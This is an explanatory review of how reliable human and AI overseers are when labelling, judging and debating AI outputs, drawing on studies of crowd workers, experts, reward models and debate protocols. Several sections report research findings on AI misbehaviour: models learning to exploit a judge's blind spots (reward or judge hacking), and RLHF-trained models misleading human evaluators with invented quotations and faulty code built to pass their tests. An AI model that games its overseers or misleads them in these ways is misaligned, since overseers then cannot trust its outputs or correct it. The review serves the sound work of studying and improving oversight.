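A simple vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to tell them apart without an answer key. The method usually starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct and estimating how often each worker confuses one answer with another. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to workers who seem reliable, and uses the new answers to re-estimate each worker's error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

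The weights can differ a great deal. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the right weight on a two-option question for a worker who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time. The better worker's answer should therefore be chosen even when five of the less accurate workers give the other answer.

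*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into the training of a language model, so that the model and the estimates of reliability improve together. Each worker i has an expertise value βᵢ between 0 and 1. For a question with K possible labels, the predicted probability that the worker chooses label y is βᵢP(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K, where P(y) is the model's probability of y. This formula treats the worker as giving the model's answer with probability βᵢ and otherwise guessing at random.

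Suppose the model is 95% sure that a comment is harmless and a worker labels it an attack. If the worker's expertise is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of 9.5%, and training on it changes the model substantially. If the worker's expertise is 0.1, the probability is 45.5%, and the label's effect on the model is about 43 times weaker.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least, so that about half the workers were barely better than chance. A model trained on the correct labels reached 96.3% accuracy, which was the upper limit for the comparison. With the workers' labels, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid and Skene's method 91.6% and majority voting 84.9%. When each comment had only one label, which makes voting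 impossible, REALM reached 92.4%, against 84.7% for ordinary training.

REALM made no real difference on a fourth dataset, whose raters had all been trained and were about equally good. This makes sense because the method helps by telling better raters from worse ones. It can therefore partly replace screening workers beforehand, and a company that has already screened them well should expect little benefit from it.

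REALM identifies expertise less well when there are only two options, as when an overseer compares two answers in RLHF. In one simulation with two options, it estimated the expertise of a worker who was right 90% of the time at 0.28, although it still ranked that worker above the others. A company could use the estimates to decide whose labels to trust most, but not as accuracy scores.

Estimating reliability also does little about mistakes that most judges share. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the AI panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. If most of the workers on a project wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a pharmacist who keeps disagreeing with them will look unreliable.

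### Why training finds systematic errors

An overseer who is right 99% of the time can still reward mostly wrong answers. Suppose that on a hard question only one in 1,000 of the model's answers is right, while one in 100 contains a mistake that the overseer always misses. The overseer judges every other answer correctly, and so misjudges only 1% of them all. But ten of every eleven rewarded answers are wrong. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so the mistake will soon become common.

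Researchers call this judge hacking, or more generally reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the average vote. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell from its early peak. Averaging removed some of the random variation, but all eight votes came from the same judge and missed the same kinds of error. When the judge was weaker still, the model learned to hack it faster.

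*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how a judge's error rate changes as a model trains against it. Small models were trained on school-level arithmetic problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. One mid-sized judge accepted 27% of wrong answers at the start and 86% after 100 to 150 steps of training. The judge stayed the same, but the model learned to write the kind of wrong answers that the judge accepted. On a separate set of problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

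Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were eventually fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of a judge with a model. Yet even the best judge went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%. It approved a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. After reading several correct steps in a row, many human overseers might not check the addition either.

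A model has to come across an overseer's mistake before training can teach the model to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), models that almost never produced the kind of answer a judge wrongly accepted did not learn to exploit that judge. This gives some protection against rare and elaborate tricks, but much less against tidy formatting or a confident tone, which models produce all the time.

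The AI judges in these experiments stayed the same throughout training, whereas people can notice a pattern and change their minds. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the judge being an AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to affect AI systems that do safety research, whose mistakes would then mostly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Google DeepMind, in a post about its debate experiments, worries that mistakes in supervision could also make a model misaligned beyond the task in which it exploited them.

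### Allowing for errors in unknown places

If more labels can't remove systematic errors, the oversight method has to work despite them. Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to do this for debate in a 2025 post for UK AISI. His method assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

In Irving's protocol, one AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to show that it is false. The human occasionally answers a small question during the debate. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and change the human's answer to any of them that comes up. If the human's real mistakes make up no more than that fraction, Bob can choose a set that contains them all. So if Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, her argument does not depend on the human answering the questions in his set correctly. Irving concludes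 that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when such a robust argument exists.

Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts from the same saved state every time, so one answer cannot influence the next, and the developers can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that the rejections stay within ε. One weakness is that Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.

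The protocol might also reject too many true statements. Suppose ε is 1% and Alice is arguing that someone on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen. If questions about warfarin make up 0.1% of all medical questions, Bob can choose every one of them and leave Alice with no human answers to rely on. One comment on the post raises this problem and asks whether Bob chooses after seeing the statement under debate. In the version with Cliff, he apparently does, because the developers save the copy of Bob after the debate's opening question. Alice would then need evidence from so many areas that Bob could not reject all of it.

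It is also unclear whether ε is a fraction of the questions that people normally receive or of the questions that trained debaters end up asking. Irving warns that these could be "super different", because training might lead debaters to concentrate on the questions that people get wrong. An overseer who is wrong about 1% of ordinary medical questions could be wrong about most of the questions in a debate. Wang's mid-sized judge shows how large the difference can be, since its error rate rose from 27% at the start to 86% later.

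A screening test made up of ordinary questions measures overseers' error rate on those questions, but training depends on their error rate on the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can find those questions by reading the debates, so they could keep drawing new test questions from the current training run, though they would still need to know the correct answers.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to discussions of AI alignment, made that objection. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no answer key to check the human's answers against. Dai could not see how anyone would measure ε without one.

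Irving gave two options. In some cases, developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams with greater expertise and more time, and compare the ordinary overseers' answers with those. Otherwise, they can choose ε based on what the system can tolerate, raising it until the AI stops making progress on the task and then lowering it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

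The first answer is more useful for judging overseers, although it works only to the extent that the expert team doesn't share the ordinary overseers' mistakes. From the second, developers learn how much error they have the resources to guard against, which may be less than their overseers make. Even a successful protocol would leave some mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving's post builds on, assumes that developers will use the resulting system only where some errors are tolerable.

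### Error limits for each check

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets a limit on the human's errors in each check instead of over all questions. A person reviews an AI's claim through a series of small checks, rejecting it as soon as one fails and accepting it after enough have passed.

In their example, an AI draws up a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, and checks it against the records. If the schedule breaks one of ten requirements, a correct check has a one in ten chance of finding the conflict, whatever the AI says.

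For each check, q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly (0.9 here), and c is the lowest probability that the person does so. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so it passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Multiplying this figure over successive checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, and the person can stop once that limit falls below a chosen target. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds even if the AI adapts its answers during the review.

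Extra checks also raise the risk that the person rejects a true claim, because a single mistaken check can be enough. If the AI always gives adequate answers, the person accepts a true claim after k checks with probability at least cᵏ. The table applies these formulas to a review that must accept no more than 5% of false claims.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Reliability of the person (c) | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
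|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |

An overseer who gets one check in ten wrong needs hardly any more checks than a perfect overseer to keep out false claims. But when each check is weak, that overseer can guarantee almost nothing about whether true claims are accepted. Overseers need less skill when checks expose a larger share of false claims. Someone who is 99% reliable does well with checks that expose half of false claims, but rather badly with checks that expose a tenth.

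Smaller checks could also help if they are easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person's reliability rises with expertise and effort and falls with the mental load of the check. In their example of checking a matrix multiplication, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. But this result depends on how much easier the small checks are, and they chose those figures for illustration.

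An overseer's average score is the wrong value for c, because the guarantee requires a reliability of at least c on every check the review reaches, including those where the AI has given the most confusing answer it can. Zhang and colleagues' proof of this guarantee is more realistic than Condorcet's theorem because it doesn't require errors to be independent from one check to the next. Their simulations used language models in both roles, so they don't provide an estimate of c for people.

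## Experts and crowd workers compared

How reliable people are depends heavily on what they are judging. A handful of crowd workers can match an expert on short, easy questions about language. But clever people do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions outside their field, even with half an hour and web access. Most oversight work falls between these two in difficulty. Researchers also tend to score everyone against answers supplied by experts, which favors the experts.

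### Easy language tasks

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to redo five tasks that experts had already done. In the most detailed comparison, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had rated the same headlines, so the researchers could measure how closely one person's ratings followed the experts' average, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

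On the six emotions, a single expert averaged 0.58 and a single worker 0.42. Over all seven scores, the averaged ratings of four workers matched one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell just short of one expert (0.69 against 0.71). All 7,000 ratings cost two dollars.

Results on the other tasks were similar. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority of ten agreed with the experts' answers 89.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 91% to 96% of the time. When workers judged which of two events happened first, the majority matched the answer key 94% of the time. In the easiest task, workers read 177 passages and said whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority disagreed with the key only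 once, by nine votes to one, on a passage where the key had wrongly classed the Egyptian president as a company executive.

Some labeling tasks require only the knowledge that any fluent reader of English has. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers describe the people who label their data, puts these tasks in a separate category, which includes rating how fluent a text is, deciding whether a headline is attractive, and choosing between two answers on everyday subjects. Judging responses to many common chatbot requests, such as requests for birthday poems, also belongs in this category.

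### Text that reads well

Crowd workers became less reliable as machines began to write more fluently. Anyone can spot a garbled translation, but noticing that a fluent one has changed the meaning requires knowing both languages. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) pointed out that the studies supporting crowd raters had used older, weaker translation systems, so their findings might not carry over to newer ones.

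Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. They took ten translations of about 1,400 passages from English into German and ten of 2,000 passages from Chinese into English. Each set of ten included two or three human translations. Professional translators marked every error they found, up to five per passage. The researchers usually deducted 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, and they deducted 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse.

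The professionals ranked the translations very differently. For Chinese, the competition's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of the nine they rated. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind the other human translation, with 3.6 points of error per passage against 5.0 for the best machine. For German, the competition's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked a human paraphrase last. The professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human versions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. That preference is a systematic error, and a model trained on such ratings would tend to learn to translate word for word.

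Some of the difference could be due to the method. The crowd workers judging Chinese had compared each translation with an English reference, not with the Chinese original. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese, the crowd workers scored all ten translations between 4.83 and 5.11. A machine translation scored highest, and one of the human versions came seventh. The professionals put the two human versions in the top two places. For German, the crowd workers got the top two right, but their scores for all ten fell within half a point, while the professionals' scores covered almost two points.

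The professionals' rankings on this simple scale were close to those from laborious error marking, so knowing both languages well seems to have mattered more than following an elaborate procedure.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) found a similar gap in judging stories, which requires no second language. Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories soon wandered off the subject. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 and covered grammar, coherence, enjoyment and relevance to a prompt. For relevance, the teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 and GPT-2's 2.54. The workers gave GPT-2's stories 3.44 and the human ones between 3.46 and 3.71, depending on the day of the experiment.

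Workers distinguished human stories from GPT-2 stories much better when they saw one of each side by side. Their relevance scores moved apart to 3.49 for the human stories and 2.70 for the GPT-2 stories, a gap more than half as large as the one the teachers found. This is encouraging for RLHF, where overseers normally compare two answers, but it works only if one of the answers is good enough to calibrate against.

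Lack of effort explains part of the rest. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. After Karpinska and colleagues removed the hasty workers from one day's ratings of human stories, the average coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the rating scale, and most workers rated only one or two. A company might get ordinary people to achieve a good part of the teachers' performance by giving them practice and making sure they read what they rate.

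Hiring crowd workers instead of teachers might not save much. Ratings of 200 stories cost $144 from the workers and $187.50 from the teachers. The teachers cost about 30% more, but it would be worth paying four times as much to raise accuracy from 70% to 90%.

A good record on a crowdwork platform does not guarantee skill. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) first used workers who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate. Their agreement was 0.139 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers replaced them with graduate students they had trained and tested. Approval rates are a weak measure of skill because customers rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more.

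Crowd workers find some qualities of a text harder to judge than others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites one study in which crowd workers tended to focus on form over content. In another, they rated most qualities acceptably but had great difficulty judging whether a text was useful or repeated itself. A worker who focused on form in the warfarin example would prefer the friendly answer, even though the stiff one has better content.

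### Questions that need specialist knowledge

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is close to a pure test of domain knowledge. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors found in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the subject got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average.

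With four options, random guessing would score 25% on average. If people either know an answer or guess, the outsiders, who scored 34%, knew about 12% of the answers, and the specialists, who scored 65%, knew about 53%. Asking more outsiders would help only on questions where some of them knew something.

Developers often report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, each answered correctly by two experts and incorrectly by most non-experts. This makes it a hard test for models but useless for measuring the gap between experts and non-experts, because its makers chose questions that showed a large gap.

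GPQA also asked people to find the answer themselves, whereas an overseer usually sees an AI's answer with an explanation, which could teach them what they need to know or mislead them. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when GPQA came out, and current models score well above the specialists. So the models that most need overseeing on such questions are often better at answering them than the experts a company could hire.

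### Answers trained to look right

An explanation is more likely to mislead people after training has rewarded the model for persuading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this increase in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models with RLHF on two tasks. For each task, people judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without being told which was which.

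In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the second task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could run the program on their own tests. The researchers knew the true answers because readers with no time limit had already settled the questions about the passages, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

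They tried two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study rarely wrote more than a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
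|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

People approved more of the outputs, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote would have been wrong even more often.

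The trained models had learned to select or invent quotations that supported their answer and to keep their arguments consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Carelessness does not explain the results, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before.

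This bears on whether overseers need more knowledge or more time. The passage contained everything needed to answer the question, and other people had answered it correctly without a time limit, so a specialist with three minutes would have had little advantage. The programmers had the relevant knowledge, but it protected them only partly. In GPQA, by contrast, people had plenty of time but lacked the knowledge. A company that finds its overseers approving wrong answers should therefore check how much time they have before paying for better qualifications.

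Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit, so their results don't show how much skill or time would have been enough. Their models were also tiny by current standards. However, later experiments with AI judges have also found that reward rises while accuracy stagnates or falls, and there is no obvious reason a more capable model would be less persuasive. When the researchers rewarded correctness, the model misled people far less, so the original reward caused the problem.

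### Whether expert labels train a better model

Better labels matter to a developer only if they produce a better model, and there is little direct evidence that experts' labels do. The cleanest test is to have experts and crowd workers label the same items, then train the same model on each set of labels. Snow and colleagues did this in 2008 with their 100 headlines, using a very simple program that scored a headline by its words. For five of the seven scores, a program trained on one worker's rating per headline did better on average than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this is because each expert's personal bias affected all 100 headlines, while the workers' ratings came from many people whose biases partly cancelled out. However, rating headlines is an easy task, and all of the programs did poorly, with correlations mostly under 0.2.

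A much larger project gave mixed results. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from more than 6,400 people. Those comparing answers about science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) needed a relevant degree, those comparing code needed work experience as software engineers, and those working in languages other than English had to be fluent. The requirements for general questions were less strict. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team discarded pairs on which their judgments differed widely.

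They then trained reward models on different parts of the data and used RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two standard sets of answer pairs, to test how often each model gave the better answer a higher score.

| Whose comparisons | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM graduates | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
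| All three of the above | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The graduates' comparisons and the general pool's gave almost equal results. The graduates supplied only about a quarter as many, which might mean that each of their comparisons was more useful. But the two groups judged different questions, so the difference could equally be due to the questions. Even on mathematics, the graduates' data did only as well as the general pool's on RM-Bench, and it did worse on JudgeBench.

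Although coding was the engineers' specialty, the reward model trained on their data did worst on the coding part of JudgeBench. It was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the general pool and 66.7% for the STEM graduates. That part has only 42 items, so the engineers trailed the general pool by just two, but their data also did worse than the graduates' on RM-Bench's coding questions. Wang and colleagues think this happened because they had asked the engineers to consider helpful comments and good style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measure only correctness. If they are right, the engineers did what the instructions required, and a company can waste expertise by asking experts to judge by the wrong criteria.

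The last step was to train a chatbot with these reward models. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests from real users, the starting model scored 62.4. Training with the reward model built from all three English-language groups raised this to 87.0, while an older NVIDIA reward model raised it to 80.7. The newer model's data was also four times as large and covered harder questions, so the specialists can't be credited with the whole difference. The reward model with the best RM-Bench score, built from the data of speakers of other languages, raised the chatbot's score only to 69.8.

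Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. This suggests the companies find specialists useful, but they have not published the comparison that would show how useful.

### Putting an expert's knowledge in writing

Once an expert has written a rubric, someone else can apply it just by reading carefully. If a pharmacist's rubric for the warfarin question requires a warning about bleeding and forbids giving an ibuprofen dose, a crowd worker who has never heard that the two drugs interact can see that answer A fails both requirements and answer B passes.

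A small AI model can also judge answers against written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that such criteria helped smaller judge models agree with human preferences. The largest effort of this kind in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for which 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 conversations about health. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' decisions better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. This standard was not very hard to meet, because physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Still, the result suggests that hiring doctors to apply existing criteria would gain little.

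Written criteria help less when applying them takes the same knowledge as writing them. To apply the criterion "Suggests a suitable alternative", for example, a grader has to know which painkillers are suitable for someone on warfarin. "Suggests paracetamol" can be applied without that knowledge, but a grader may then reject a different alternative that is just as good.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists, most of them at Yale, examined 250 questions from four physics tests on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, as wrong. In 95 cases, the model's answer was right and the grader had failed to recognise it. For one question about the tension in a rope, the answer key gave √6P/18 and the model gave the equivalent P/(3√6). The grader marked this wrong because it is a program that compares formulas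 by their form.

A more capable grader mostly prevents correct answers from being rejected. On the two tests that used fixed rules, graders rejected correct answers in 88 of the 130 cases. On the two that used a language model as a judge, they did so in only 7 of 120. But in 104 of those 120 cases, the question or the expert's answer was flawed, and a better grader would only have applied the mistake more consistently.

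### Where experts go wrong

Across all four tests, the physicists found faulty questions or answer keys in 143 of the 250 cases and real mistakes by the model in 12. Most of the faulty questions came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be among the hardest tests available. The audit excluded 86 of the 202 questions in that part, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. On another test, which specialists in condensed matter theory wrote, the auditors repaired 29 of 50 questions and discarded one. Many of the faults were missing assumptions that the writers probably thought too obvious to mention.

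A wrong answer in the key does more harm in training than in a test, because training rewards the model for making the expert's mistake and not for answering correctly. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers should expect some of these errors and use training methods that work despite them.

Experts can make such mistakes even in their own research. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several of them wrong. When the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The remaining problem was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues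 admit that it involved some play on the terms of the question.

Checking an expert's answer only when a model's answer differs misses any mistake they both make. The audit of the four physics tests had the same limitation, because it covered only questions the model had apparently answered wrong. The true number of wrong answer keys may therefore be higher than either project found.

Even so, looking for disagreement is an easy way to find experts' mistakes. In 2008, the disagreement of nine out of ten crowd workers was enough to expose the expert error about the Egyptian president. In 2026, exposing errors in theoretical physics this way takes a frontier model. Anyone building an answer key could have a strong model attempt each question and return the disputed ones to the expert, who would still settle them. Chandra and colleagues think human experts also remain necessary for deciding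 which problems are worth solving, a task at which they found current models weak.

Experts also disagree with one another. Among the six professionals who marked translations from Chinese, the strictest found 6.3 points of error per passage and the most lenient found 3.5, although their workloads were similar. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 professional ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese, so projects that hire experts still need many labels.

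Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers discuss the stories they had disagreed on most. About 20% of the time, one of them departed from their own earlier rating because of simple lapses. In other cases, one teacher had missed a reference or the two had treated slang differently. After talking, they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from how strict each teacher was. The teachers said a standard rubric would have helped.

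### Signs that a task needs experts

One can often tell whether a task needs experts by looking at a sample of the work. It probably doesn't if a careful reader could judge an answer from the question, the answer itself and a short web search. Experts are probably needed when the answers all read well and differ mainly in whether they are true.

A small trial is more reliable. The company has experts decide the correct answers for about 100 items without a time limit, then gives the same items to the cheaper workers. With 100 items, a measured accuracy of 70% could be off by about nine points either way. That many items is enough to tell workers who are right 70% of the time from experts who are right 90% of the time, but telling 85% from 90% would take several hundred. The trial should use answers from the model currently in training, since people who can judge an untrained model's answers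 may be fooled by a trained one's.

Several results would point towards experts:

- The workers give similar scores to answers that are known to differ greatly in quality, as they did with the human and GPT-2 stories. Including a few such pairs on purpose makes this easy to spot.
- Accuracy stays low when the workers have three times as long. If it rises, the company should pay for time.
- Going from one worker per item to five or nine barely helps, which means that the workers are making the same mistakes.
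- The mistakes favour one kind of answer, such as the longer, friendlier or more literal one.
- The workers still do badly with criteria that an expert has written. If the criteria bring them up to standard, the company needs experts only to write them.

The experts should also judge some of the items independently, to show how much they agree. The teachers agreed fairly well on whether GPT-2's stories were relevant to the prompt, but no more than chance on how enjoyable the stories were. When a question is a matter of taste like this, a company would do better to ask a sample of the people who will use the model than to pay a few experts.

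## Debate experiments with human judges

If debate works as intended, a company can choose judges who are good at weighing arguments and worry less about how much they know about the subject. Researchers have tested this by having people judge debates on questions they could not answer alone and counting how often they picked the right side. Debate usually helped, though the share of correct verdicts ranged from about half to 88%. None of the experiments was designed to compare strong judges with weak ones, so most of the evidence about skill comes from who the judges were.

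### Debates between people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an early, informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a layperson sided with the liar. The question was whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and BPP is similar except that its algorithms may use random numbers and sometimes be wrong. The debaters could point to a short piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question.

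Irving and Askell worried that a human liar would reveal the lie, for example by taking longer to reply, so they kept conversation with the judge to a minimum. As a result, the honest debater didn't notice that the judge had misread the question. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions, and a second group of laypeople also gave verdicts after reading the finished transcript. A computer scientist would not have misread the question, but letting a layperson ask about it was a much easier remedy.

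They also tried debates about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, only rectangles that the debaters drew on it and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest debater usually won by forcing the disagreement into a smaller and smaller part of the picture. Irving and Askell were wary of this result because a judge could expose a human liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to list as many details as they could, whereas an AI might lie fluently at that speed.

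Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions in one or two turns, and the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues suggest several reasons in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges had 90 seconds to skim the story, and they may have learned more from that than from the debaters' extracts. The judges also could not ask questions. Debaters had little reason to fear that misleading arguments would be exposed, since the debate ended after at most one rebuttal.

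Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely, but let them question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

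Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would occur about 4% of the time, and the true benefit of debate could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The comparison was also not perfectly fair, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months into the project and the participants changed over that time. Still, debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story.

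The researchers then examined the roughly two dozen debates that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring at least two rounds would prevent that last mistake without the need for better judges.

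The judges also had trouble knowing how sure to be. They gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right one, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. Someone who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored higher by saying 50% at once. Someone who was right in 84% of debates and always said 84% would have scored between −0.7 and −0.8. Overconfidence was part of the problem, since when debate judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

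Replacing the human debaters with GPT-4 removed the advantage of debate. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at misleading them. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges' measured reliability therefore depends on how skilled the deceiver is, and a company that tests its judges against a model that is bad at deception will overrate them.

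### Judges hired for the work

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, and the human judges were not from a debate team. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judges again never saw the story, but software checked the debaters' quotations against it.

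The researchers hired 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, trained them, and kept 21. They chose whom to keep by how well people agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They did not use the correct answers, so that a company could select judges the same way for questions with no answer key. The judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks before the final test.

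With only the question and the two possible answers, judges were right 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who could read the story at leisure would be expected to get at least 89%, so debate made up for almost all of the judges' disadvantage in not being able to read it. The evidence that judges did better with debate than with a consultant was strong when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but only just significant when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The 953 test verdicts came from only 21 people, who all judged the same batch of 47 questions, so the results depend on a small sample of both people and questions.

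In the short-story debates, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. Asking questions did help the judge in the computer science debate, probably because a layperson can misunderstand a dispute about complexity classes more easily than one about a short story. Allowing questions is probably most useful when judges might not know what the dispute is about.

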